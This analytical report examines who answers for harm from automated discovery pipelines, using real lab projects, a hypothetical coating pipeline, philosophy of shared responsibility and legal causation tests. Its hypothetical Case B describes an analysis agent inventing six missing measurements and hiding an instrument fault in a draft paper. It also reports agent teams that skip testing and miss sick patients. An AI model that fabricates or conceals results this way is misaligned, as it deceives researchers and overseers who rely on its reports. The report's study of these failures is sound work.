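# Who answers for harm from automated scientific discovery pipelines

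## How automated discovery pipelines work and who takes part in them

An automated discovery pipeline is a chain of AI models, simulators and laboratory robots that proposes, selects, makes and tests candidates with few human decisions between steps. A candidate may be a drug molecule, a battery material or a recipe for producing a protein. Chemists describe the underlying routine as a cycle of designing, making, testing and analysing. Robots have done much of the making and testing for years, but software that reads the results and picks the next experiment is newer. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, counts laboratory automation as a "self-driving laboratory" only once a closed loop both chooses and interprets the experiments.

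An automated discovery pipeline can make something dangerous or report something false. In either case, someone may have to explain what happened, pay for the damage or take a penalty. The responsible party can differ under liability law, safety law and research integrity rules.

This report uses one invented pipeline throughout so that comparisons rest on the same facts. A principal investigator (the scientist who leads a project) at university U wants a better protective coating. Company M supplies the AI model, and vendor S supplies a toxicity simulator. L, a cloud laboratory, owns the robots and carries out experiments that customers or their software order remotely. Company P sells the resulting coating. U and the investigator are the pipeline's operator because they set its goal and run it.

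### One candidate, from goal to draft

Suppose the investigator asks for a clear, hard-wearing coating and sets limits on cost and ingredients. M's model returns a few hundred compounds, each as a machine-readable structure with a sentence or two of reasoning. For one of them, number 212, S's simulator predicts a toxicity score from the structure. The score is below the cutoff that the investigator chose, so 212 goes forward, but only its structure and score are passed on. The model's reasoning is left out, along with whatever S knows about the kinds of compound on which its simulator does badly.

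L's robots need more exact instructions than a chemical structure. One well-documented example is a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston biotechnology company, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 model to cut the cost of making a protein outside living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had the model write the design for each plate of reactions as a structured file. Validation code then checked the file for layout, controls, replicates, available ingredients and permitted volumes, and Ginkgo's software turned the files that passed into instrument runs. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed. These checks covered only whether the robots could carry out the design. They didn't cover whether the product could hurt anyone, which hardly mattered because the test protein was harmless. A coating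 pipeline with only this sort of check would have no hazard filter, so the invented pipeline relies entirely on S to screen for hazards.

The robots then mix, heat and measure, but they may not do exactly what the file specified. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the conditions that were commanded, those that occurred and those the instruments observed. At Ginkgo, the standard incubation was 20 hours, but plates sometimes sat for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. An agent that sees only the final yields has a hard time telling whether a poor result came from the recipe or from how it was carried out. For the first three rounds, GPT-5 received little more than protein yields. From the fourth round, the data also included actual incubation times, liquid-handling errors and reagent lot numbers.

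Last, an analysis agent reads L's measurements, ranks the compounds and drafts a report. In the invented pipeline, this agent runs on M's model. The model at the start of the pipeline uses the ranking to propose the next few hundred compounds.

People can still intervene at several points. The investigator can tighten the goal or the toxicity cutoff before anything runs. L can refuse an order or stop the robots, and its technicians handle the bottles and plates. Someone can look at the raw measurements before the draft goes to a journal, and P can test the coating before selling it. The systems now running give some idea of whether anybody does these things.

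### Three laboratories and their people

Over six rounds in six months, the Ginkgo project's laboratory ran 480 plates designed by GPT-5, with 29,527 different reaction mixtures, and cut the cost of the test protein from a published best of $698 per gram to $422. Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as mostly preparing, loading and unloading supplies. This is a fair description of the robots' daily running, but people did quite a lot more, according to the same paper. Ginkgo's staff wrote every instrument protocol. They tested the stock solutions by hand and changed those that formed solids or dispensed badly. Between rounds they bought ingredients that the model had suggested, and improved the DNA template and the cell extract. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the need for human oversight of protocol improvements and reagent handling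 among the project's limitations.

The choice of which designs to run is more relevant to responsibility. In the first three rounds, a second language model, prompted to act as a principal investigator, critiqued and scored the valid designs. The next two rounds had no scoring, and costs kept falling. In the last round, the team graded the model's reasoning against a rubric written by human experts.

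Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, a unit-conversion bug in GPT-5's code left only glucose and ribose in every well. The robots ran the plate, and it produced no protein. This plate illustrates why *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, calls for different evaluators for an instrument's success and a result's scientific validity.

The other flawed plate held more liquid than the specification allowed, because the model had tried to squeeze in extra ingredients. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* appears to describe the same incident and adds a detail missing from the paper. It says the model had set the amount of water to a negative number, and technicians who saw the problem ran the experiment anyway at a larger volume. Smith and colleagues, however, write that they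 discovered the flaws after the experiment had run. No harm resulted, but if someone had been hurt, a court would want to know exactly when a person first noticed the problem. The published accounts don't settle that, even though the project is carefully described.

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto gave an agent the narrower job of choosing the order in which an instrument should measure the 28 wells of one plate of dye-making reactions, and interpreting the results. People prepared the plate. A researcher approved the campaign's limits (the objective, method, number of injections and permitted wells), separately switched the agent on, and could stop it at any time. After that, the agent didn't need approval for individual measurements. During the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, 8 hours and 27 minutes,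 it submitted 13 wells for measurement and analysed 16 results.

Software checks blocked or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, including an attempt to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled execution. About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher raised the limit from 20 injections to 30 so that every well would be measured. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The researcher had every right to want this harmless change, but an investigator relying on the approval form alone would have had the wrong limit. Liu and colleagues report this themselves, and add that nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign and that their checks don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

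The A-Lab at Berkeley, the third example, makes inorganic powders, bakes them and scans them with X-rays through the night. If a rack jams or a sample spills, the line halts and an alert wakes a graduate student, who tries to fix the fault from bed using the laboratory's cameras. Sisson reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (2026) that the laboratory works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, while people set the research direction and refine the machines. The A-Lab's best-known paper, from 2023, needed a correction after outside researchers questioned its claims.

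Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, distinguish three levels of autonomy. A "tool" executes defined tasks under direct supervision, an "analyst" works within boundaries that people set, and a "scientist" forms hypotheses and opens new lines of inquiry. The three laboratories operate mostly at the analyst level, though GPT-5 went beyond it when it suggested ingredients that weren't on its list. As of July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and colleagues knew of no verified case in which a system had made a genuinely new discovery and confirmed it by experiment from end to end.

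*Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) applies to these laboratories an old finding that when machines take over routine tasks, people are left to handle rare, high-stakes failures without the practice they need. Ordinary laboratory safety makes this worse because it assumes a trained person in the room will notice a reaction starting to run away, as *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, points out. A student watching through a camera at 3 a.m. can see a jammed rack, but fumes are harder to detect that way.

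### The actors

The OpenAI project involved two organisations that worked closely together, but newer arrangements are looser. In March 2026 Ginkgo opened its Cloud Lab to outside researchers, at prices from $39 a run. According to Ginkgo Bioworks, a customer submits a protocol in plain language, and an AI agent returns a price and an assessment of whether the machines can run it. The company that builds a laboratory need not operate it. Novo is buying an autonomous laboratory from Ginkgo for its own site in Massachusetts, Chowdhry reports in *Ginkgo Bioworks To Build Autonomous Lab At Novo's New U.S. R&D Site*. Instruments can come from another firm. Araceli Biosciences and Ginkgo Bioworks (2026) announced in October that they were bringing Araceli's cell imaging to Nebula, Ginkgo's autonomous laboratory.

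So a single candidate can pass through many organisations, some of which have had no contact with each other. The table shows what each would typically know and control in the invented pipeline.

| Actor | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (M) | How it trained and tested the model, and common failures; usually little about a given customer's project | Training, safeguards, updates, terms of use |
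| Data provider | Where the measurements in its database came from, and which are missing | What enters the database and what it corrects |
| Simulator vendor (S) | The compounds on which it tested the simulator, and the error rates | The prediction method and the stated limits of use |
| Integrator (whoever connects the parts) | What information each connection passes on or drops | The connections, the checks between stages, the logging |
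| Cloud laboratory (L) | What the robots really did, which instruments failed, who handled what; perhaps not what the compound is for | Accepting or refusing orders, protective equipment, stopping a run |
| Institution (U) | Its staff's training and the approvals it gave | Employment, internal approvals, misconduct inquiries |
| Principal investigator | The goal, the cutoff and the draft; seldom the inner workings of the model or simulator | The goal, how much to verify, whether to publish |
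| Funder | The proposal and the progress reports | Money and the conditions attached to it |
| Publisher | The manuscript and any data that the authors supply | Review, acceptance, correction, retraction |
| Seller (P) | The formula, its own tests, customers' complaints | Product testing, labels, sale, recall |

The table rarely shows knowledge and control in the same row. S knows where its simulator is weak, but the investigator, who doesn't know this, chooses the cutoff. The table also leaves out the technicians, who are closest to the material. Judging by a Ginkgo Bioworks job advertisement for an intern at Nebula, they load, operate, take down and troubleshoot runs. A technician may know nothing about a compound beyond the label on the vial. Xu and colleagues insist on assessing the whole connected system, including human decisions, so that a platform's label doesn't hide who is responsible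 for its objectives or for recovery when something fails.

### Two cases

**Case A: the hazardous coating.** Compound 212 is a respiratory sensitiser, meaning that breathing it can cause asthma. Nobody involved at any stage wants to make anything toxic, but S's simulator misses the hazard and gives the compound a low toxicity score. The score clears the investigator's cutoff, and nobody reviews 212 individually before L's robots make a batch. When a dispenser jams, a technician at L opens the enclosure to clear it, breathes in some of the powder and develops asthma. The coating performs very well. P takes up the formula, with the simulator's score in the accompanying file, and puts the product on sale. Some months later, a customer sands down a coated surface and also develops asthma.

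In **Case B**, the coating is harmless and nobody gets hurt, but the analysis agent invents measurements. L's robots run a wear test on 40 samples overnight, and an instrument fault leaves six of them without readings. Instead of reporting the six gaps, as it should, the agent fills them with plausible numbers, computes an average over all 40 and drafts a paper in which the new coating clearly outlasts the old one. The fault appears in L's instrument files but not in the draft. The investigator reads only the draft, finds it convincing and publishes it. Another group later tries to repeat the result and fails.

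(An agent can handle this properly. The one in Toronto flagged two wells as possible failed transfers, and both ended the campaign without usable data.)

### Explaining, compensating, sanctioning, blaming

"Who is responsible?" combines at least four questions about these cases. The first is who must produce the records and explain how 212 got from a list of structures into a technician's lungs. The second is who must compensate the technician and the customer. The third is whom an authority may sanction, for instance with a fine, a ban on operating or exclusion from research funding. The fourth is who deserves blame, a moral judgement that usually assumes the person could have known better and acted differently.

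*Accountability* is the duty to explain what happened and bear the consequences, whether or not one was at fault. *Liability* is narrower, a legal duty to compensate for harm. Neither requires blame. P might have to pay the injured customer under strict liability, which does not depend on proof of carelessness, even if sensible observers thought P had behaved well. Conversely, an investigator who publishes without opening the data files may deserve blame but escape sanction because the applicable misconduct rules require a worse state of mind. Blame is also the hardest of the four to assign when many people each contributed a little, a difficulty philosophers call the problem of many hands.

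Each body of rules addresses some of these and neglects others. Liability law mainly provides compensation, and it generally applies only after someone has suffered a loss. Safety law is meant to prevent injury, so it can require tests, records and protective equipment beforehand and punish their absence even if no one is hurt. Research-integrity rules call for the investigator to account for the data and correct the paper, and they allow sanctions for misconduct, but they aren't meant to compensate the group that wasted a year trying to repeat Case B.

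## Why responsibility is hard to place when many people and machines contribute

Almost everyone in Case A has an excuse for the technician's asthma. M's staff can say that their model only proposed compound 212 and filtering was somebody else's job. S never promised that its simulator would catch everything. L's robots made what the order specified, and the investigator relied on a specialist vendor's score. All of this is true, and if these are all good excuses, nobody deserves any blame.

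In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. In government, so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson prefers to ask about each person separately, because he thinks the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole organisation, distort the idea of responsibility. On this view, people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

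A lot then depends on which excuses we accept, and Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts few. L might argue that if it had refused to make 212, another cloud laboratory would have taken the order. But the other laboratory could say the same about L, and then no one would be responsible. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or careless. Being unable to foresee the exact mistake is also no excuse for people who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The investigator had no way of knowing that 212 was a sensitiser, but anyone who runs hundreds of compounds through a toxicity simulator should expect it to miss something.

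Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Dozens of people contributed in some way to "a technician developed asthma", but far fewer contributed to "nobody looked at 212 individually before the robots made a batch". Those few are mainly the investigator, who set up no check beyond the cutoff, and whoever accepts orders at L.

Even so, Thompson concedes that a large organisation can do more harm than its members' separate mistakes seem to add up to. Thompson would also hold responsible the people who designed the organisation, or who knew about a flaw in it and had the power to fix it. They can be hard to identify afterwards, because many people contribute to a design too. Thompson therefore wants organisations to appoint overseers in advance, who would watch for such flaws and answer for it if they failed to. The overseers should be both independent and well informed, which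 is hard to achieve because the people who know an organisation best usually have close ties to people in it.

The division of blame does not determine who pays compensation. Thompson (2004) points out in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one person can be more to blame than another without owing a proportionate share of the compensation.

### When every stage meets its target

In Thompson's examples, such as the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, some people clearly made mistakes, but a discovery pipeline can cause harm even if every stage performs as promised.

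Suppose the investigator scales the pipeline up to 100,000 candidates, and L adds its own hazard screen before the robots make anything. (This scale is plausible, since the Ginkgo project tested nearly 30,000 mixtures.) One candidate in a thousand is hazardous, which makes 100 hazardous candidates. S promised that its simulator would miss no more than 5% of them, and the simulator misses five. L promised that its screen would miss no more than 20% of the hazardous candidates that reach it, and the screen misses one of the five, which the robots then make.

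If the two checks fail independently, each of the 100 hazardous candidates has a 1% chance of passing both (0.05 × 0.20). Over many runs of this size, an average of one per run would get through. The chance that at least one gets through in a given run is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Candidates run | Hazardous | Left after S's simulator | Left after L's screen | Chance that at least one is made |
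|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 5 | 1 | 63% |

S and L do equally well in every row. Only the number of candidates changes, and the investigator chose it. To make a run of 100,000 as safe as a run of 1,000, the two checks together would have to miss one hazardous candidate in 10,000 instead of one in 100. But S may not know how many candidates its customers run, and L sees only those that the simulator has passed. The investigator knows the number but perhaps neither miss rate, so it is quite possible that nobody ever multiplies the number of candidates by the miss rates.

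The figures are also optimistic. If S and L trained their checks on similar data, both checks may miss the same unusual compounds, and as many as five could get through.

It seems wrong to blame S or L for meeting the targets that their customer accepted. The better candidate for blame is whoever decided that these two checks were good enough for 100,000 compounds, if anyone did. S and L still helped to cause the harm, and there are formal ways of measuring how much. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, stress that causing something is different from being to blame for it. They mention NHS England guidance that advises patient-safety investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues think this goes too far, since an investigator who can't talk about causes can't explain how the patient came to harm.

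### From one organisation to a supply chain

Computers make the problem worse. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, restates the barriers and applies them to machine learning. On this account, someone is to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault in doing so, and the barriers make one or the other hard to see.

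The first barrier is the problem of many hands, where so many contribute that it is hard to tell who caused what. Another is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, so that nobody asks whether a particular error was careless. People may also blame the computer. The investigator in Case B might say that the AI made up the numbers, which is true but leaves out who chose to rely on it. The last barrier is ownership without liability, where software companies keep their rights in a product while their terms of use disclaim responsibility for what it does.

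Machine learning changes how bugs make responsibility hard to place. A conventional bug is a departure from what the program was meant to do, and people can at least ask who introduced it. When S's simulator misses 5% of hazardous compounds, it is working to specification, so there may be no faulty line of code to find.

Cooper and colleagues add that accountability needs a *forum*, a term they take from the political scientist Mark Bovens. A forum is a person or body to whom someone must explain their conduct, and who can ask questions and perhaps impose a penalty. They think the people who were harmed belong in it. The technician at L certainly does, but has never dealt with M or S and may not know that either company was involved.

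Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that separate organisations now run separate systems, with data flowing between them. In the 1990s, by contrast, a vendor would typically assemble a program, including parts that others had written, and sell the finished product. Their example of the newer arrangement is a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which collects readings from thermometers belonging to other people. Each organisation controls its own part but may not have heard of the others, and usually understands little about those more than a step or two away. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the *accountability horizon*.

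An error can easily travel past that horizon. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin explains in a commentary on their paper that a fault in one company's system can spread automatically into the systems that depend on it, and that companies further along may find out only when their own customers complain. Even then, they may not be able to tell where it started. In Case A, for example, P learns from a customer with asthma about a weakness in a simulator that P has never used.

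*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) offers several possible reasons why S might not warn everybody. Suppliers probably keep some knowledge of risks to themselves to protect commercial secrets. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Or the risk may not exist until someone combines the parts. For instance, a simulator that is good enough for ranking compounds becomes dangerous when an investigator uses its score as the only safety check. The paper proposes to allocate responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems sensible, but the four tests can easily identify different organisations as responsible, as they do with S's simulator and the investigator's cutoff.

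The same thing can happen with a single language model. Its behaviour depends partly on a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the user normally doesn't see. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions, often without the others knowing. Suppose the integrator in Case B had told the analysis agent always to return a complete table. That request is harmless until an instrument fails, when it might encourage the agent to fill in the missing values. Should the integrator answer only for its own instruction, or also for how it combined with M's instructions and L's broken instrument? The paper raises this question about biased outputs and leaves it open.

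Outsiders have trouble even listing the organisations involved. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), researchers have written a good deal about the theory of AI supply chains but documented relatively little about who supplies whom. Cobbe and colleagues think it has become much harder to find the right organisation to hold to account, but they don't conclude that holding one organisation to account is always wrong.

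### Teams of AI agents

Some of the contributors are now software. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people are less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, because each feels less responsible. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for a similar effect in AI agents.

In one experiment, a single agent and a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers, each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. All the agents ran on the same Anthropic model. They were told that the program should catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%.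 That would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if it treated nobody else. No program could meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams chose worse than the single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 1 to 5 points for the two weakest.

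In the teams, the manager divided the work into eight pieces, and the programmers mostly kept to their own pieces. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data and to notice that it was missing sick patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points, and these three differences in behaviour statistically account for 84% of it. The behaviour labels call for caution because they came from another language model that had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support each label with a quotation from the transcript.

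Srinivasan and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding reviewers, and in some versions told them to consider the safety of the whole system. They also tried telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Neither change closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start and put one programmer in charge of safety, with permission to change any file.

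The evidence is weaker outside the sepsis task. When the agents built a news recommender, the gap was between 3 and 17 points, and diffusion of responsibility consistently helped explain it for only one model. When agents wrote consulting proposals in a third set of tests, the gap was clear for one older model but smaller or absent for most of the others. All the models were Anthropic's, and none of the tasks involved a laboratory.

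Still, a discovery pipeline could go wrong in the same way. The model proposes, the simulator scores, and the analysis agent writes, but nobody has the task of checking the whole pipeline. Adding a reviewer to each stage may not help much. The remedy that worked will be hard to copy because it relied on one agent having authority over everything, and nobody in the invented pipeline has that authority. The investigator comes closest but can't change S's simulator or see all of L's records.

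Blaming the agents would be odd, because a person decided to run the team without a safety lead and the agents did the tasks they had been given. That is normally what users want, and Srinivasan and colleagues note that agents who take initiative outside their assigned tasks can also be dangerous.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be harms that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Andreas Matthias made this argument about learning machines in 2004 and called the result a *responsibility gap*. Robert Sparrow later applied it to autonomous weapons.

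A responsibility gap would be a different problem from many hands, because even a perfect investigation would find no one to blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, illustrates the difference with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out how responsible each one was.

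Going by the chapter's account, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. It is fair to blame people for what a process does only if they can control it once it has started.
2. A learning machine makes decisions that its makers and users can neither reliably predict nor influence at the time.
3. So it is unfair to blame the makers or users for those decisions.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because praise and punishment can't affect it.
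5. So when such a decision does harm, there is nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Case B seems to fit. Nobody told the analysis agent to invent six measurements, and nobody was watching when it did.

Critics usually attack premise 1. The chapter's counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway, has one and injures a cyclist. The driver had no control of the car at that moment, but is responsible for having taken the risk. Similarly, people who deploy an autonomous system are responsible for the kinds of harm they know, or ought to know, it can cause. The investigator in Case B ought to have known that language models sometimes make up data. In Case A, too, a simulator's failure to spot a toxic compound is one of the most predictable things that could go wrong.

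The chapter acknowledges that this reply has a limit: there may still be a gap in responsibility if nobody could have foreseen the harm. This matters more for discovery pipelines than for self-driving cars. The ways a car can hurt someone are fairly familiar, but a discovery pipeline is meant to find things nobody has seen before, and some of them could be harmful in new ways.

**Duties attached to roles** cover part of what is left, since they can require people to find out what they don't know. A driver who runs a red light isn't excused by claiming not to know the rule. An investigator has a duty to check the data before publishing, and L's managers have a duty to learn what their technicians might breathe in. But Porter and colleagues warn that people in these roles aren't blameworthy just because they failed to prevent a harm. Suppose a safety officer at L asks what is in the vial, gets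 a wrong answer that there was no reason to doubt, and the technician is hurt. Blaming the officer would be scapegoating, even though the officer had the duty.

Another possibility is **collective responsibility**, which means blaming the group as a whole. It can be appealing when the harm is serious and each individual's part in it was small. The standard worry, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* describes, is that it is unjust to members who did not directly cause the harm. Thompson objects that it either makes everyone in an organisation equally guilty or excuses them all. (Thompson does not object to fining organisations, and thinks one can do so without deciding whether they are moral agents.) A more basic difficulty in the invented pipeline is that M, S, L, U and P are not an organisation. They have no joint board or budget, and they never decided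 together to make 212. One can blame each of the five separately, but that brings back the question of which one to blame.

Finally, some philosophers **deny that there is a gap**, or that it matters. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, which is about joint action by people, not machines, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short whenever many people act together. They attribute the mistake to how others have analysed such cases. The handbook chapter argues that even if nobody is to blame, an engineer can still repair the system to prevent a recurrence, and society can show respect for a victim in other ways, such as by holding a funeral.

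The point about repair is right but incomplete, because somebody has to want to do the repairs. S might not improve its simulator if nobody ever blames it for the misses. The point about respect won't impress a technician who can no longer work with powders. The technician probably needs money most, and that doesn't have to depend on blame.

For Cases A and B, the example of the driver seems enough to show that at least one person bears some responsibility, because the investigator should have expected harms of that kind. It doesn't follow that the investigator bears all or even most of it.

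### The person who approved it

Many organisations try to avoid this dispute by requiring a human to approve what the machine proposes. Suppose U requires a reviewer to sign off on every compound before L's robots make it. When compound 212 injures the technician, the file will contain the signature of the reviewer who approved it.

The reviewer's position is what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest to the machine absorbs the blame and so protects its makers and owners. Porter and colleagues describe the same danger, because a human kept "in the loop" to close the responsibility gap may have had little knowledge of the failure and little control over it. They report that researchers have documented this concern in the car industry, defence and healthcare.

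People who can veto an automated system's decisions can still have little control over it. Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although a human was nominally in charge of every launch. According to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the operators had ten seconds to overrule the computer. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training in a very complex system.

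Reviewers can run out of time in a laboratory as well as on a battlefield. Suppose U's reviewer has 400 compounds to approve in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, that leaves 72 seconds per compound, which is long enough to read a structure and a score. If a proper look took ten minutes, the reviewer could manage 48 compounds a day, and a single day's queue would take more than eight days to clear.

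Another problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to go along with a computer's suggestion even when there are signs that it is wrong. This would be hard to resist in the earlier example, where five of the roughly 100,000 candidates that pass S's simulator are hazardous, or one in 20,000. A reviewer who approves 400 a day would meet a hazardous one about every fifty working days and would be right to agree with the computer on all the other days.

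More time for review would not have saved the technician, because the file for 212 contains only a structure and a low toxicity score, and neither shows that S's simulator does badly on compounds of this type. The reviewer would deserve much blame only if the file included that information and the reviewer had the training to understand it and the authority to say no. Otherwise, more of the blame belongs to whoever set the quota and designed the form.

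One way to avoid the queue is to approve limits instead of individual items, as the researcher in Toronto did. This takes far less time, but then nobody has approved any particular sample. Another is to review everything afterwards. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist quoted in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*, expects scientists to start the day by reviewing the experiments and analyses their agents ran overnight. That would be a good way to catch the invented measurements in Case B, but in Case A the robots would already have made the powder.

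Holding the approver responsible works fairly well in Case B. The investigator had only one draft to review and no queue, and could have asked for L's instrument files at any time before submitting the paper. Those files showed that six readings were missing.

### Does research need a new kind of accountability?

In September 2026, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that the use of agents "does not fundamentally alter the nature of accountability". They imagine AI agents that trade data, ideas and laboratory time with each other across many institutions, but they expect most questions of liability to fit current practice. Scientists already work in large teams spread over several institutions, with different roles and duties, and they think agents might enlarge these collaborations without changing their nature.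 In their view, the main requirement is a clear record of which person or agent did what, and why. If an experiment damages some equipment, a review of the record should show whether the fault lay in the design or the execution.

In *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) worry that nobody may be fully responsible when researchers rely too heavily on AI agents. They compare these researchers to people who have crashed a Tesla while using its driving assistance. The machine can't be accountable because it isn't a moral agent. But the researchers aren't fully responsible either if they lacked training, didn't know the system's limitations, or couldn't check a result that was too complicated for them.

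Hosseini and colleagues also expect the problem to grow, because agents may take over the routine work that teaches young researchers to check results. There will also be fewer people to report misconduct, which is how some of the worst cases have been discovered.

The two papers are closer than they look. Tomašev and colleagues assume that the agents will work inside established institutions, under supervision and within safety limits. Hosseini and colleagues describe what happens if the supervision is poor. Tomašev and colleagues even share some of their concerns: they mention automation bias, and expect that more AI-generated research will require more human experts to review it. They leave open whether existing arrangements can be adapted to handle the volume. (One might add that Google DeepMind builds systems of this kind, and has an interest in concluding that the rules of accountability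 can stay much as they are.)

The gap that Hosseini and colleagues describe depends a lot on the word "fully". An untrained reviewer may deserve less blame, but Thompson would say that some of the missing responsibility lies with whoever assigned that reviewer to check the results. Most of the gap therefore looks more like the old problem of many hands, in which the responsible people exist but are hard to identify. The exception is a result that no human could have checked, however well trained. Even then, someone chose to publish it or act on it, and could have waited.

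Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor", who would take responsibility for the integrity of any AI-assisted work. The role is close to that of Thompson's overseers and the safety lead in the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues. Like a responsibility map, it has the advantage of establishing, before anything goes wrong, who will have to answer. But the safety lead could change any file, whereas a guarantor who had to approve 400 compounds by the end of the day and had no power to stop the robots would be a moral crumple zone. To do the job in the invented pipeline, U's guarantor would need to see S's error rates for each type of compound and L's raw instrument files, and be able to halt a run at L without asking the investigator first.

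## Working out which stage caused the harm

Anyone who has to explain what caused the technician's asthma, whether a guarantor at U or a judge, usually starts with the *but-for test*. Under this test, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

By this test, the harm in Case A has several causes. The technician would not have breathed in the powder if M's model had not proposed 212, if S's simulator had given it a high toxicity score, if L had refused the order, or if the dispenser had not jammed. P's decision to sell the coating came too late to affect the technician, but it is a but-for cause of the customer's asthma.

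Other factors are harder to classify. A stricter cutoff might have stopped 212, depending on how low its score was. A human reviewer who saw only the structure and the score would probably have let it through. The test depends on what would have happened otherwise, and people can honestly disagree about that.

### When either cause would have been enough

The but-for test fails when causes are redundant. Suppose lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned it down. The forest would still have burned if only one of them had been absent, so the test implies that neither caused the fire.

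This could easily happen in a pipeline. Suppose the investigator, worried about losing good coatings, had also told the pipeline to make the twenty most promising compounds regardless of their toxicity scores, and 212 was one of them. Either the low score or the override would then have been enough to get 212 made. S can truthfully say that a correct score would have changed nothing, and the investigator can say the same about leaving out the override.

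Lawyers address this problem with the NESS test, which counts something as a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) traces the test to the legal scholars Hart and Honoré and its detailed form to Richard Wright. To apply it, one lists events that happened and that together were enough to produce the harm, then removes one. If the rest are no longer enough, the removed event was a cause.

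In the override example, one such set contains M's proposal, S's low score, L's run, the jam and the opening of the enclosure. Without the score, the other events in the set would not have led to 212 being made, so the score is a cause. A second set contains the override instead of the score, so the override is a cause too. In the original Case A, which has no override, the NESS test identifies the same causes as the but-for test.

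Porter and colleagues recommend NESS for accidents involving AI, as a threshold that doesn't rank the causes, and they also apply it to omissions. That is useful here because the most important fact about Case A may be that nobody looked at 212 individually. But this omission was also the funder's and P's. Halpern raises the same difficulty about a patient whom one doctor should have treated and ninety-nine other doctors also didn't treat. Halpern's approach can use norms to distinguish the one doctor from the others. A seat belt that falls short of the legal standard might count as a cause of a death, while one that met the standard and broke in an extreme crash might not. So if L's rules required a review, L's omission counts for more than the funder's. On this approach, the causal question depends partly on who had a duty.

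Halpern's main objection is that NESS leaves "sufficient" undefined. Suppose Pamela drinks poisoned tea, and someone shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, which would make the poisoner a cause. Wright replies that Pamela also had to be alive when the poison took effect. Halpern doesn't see how this helps, since Pamela dies whether or not that condition holds. The laboratory equivalent is a technician who already had asthma from another powder when exposed to 212.

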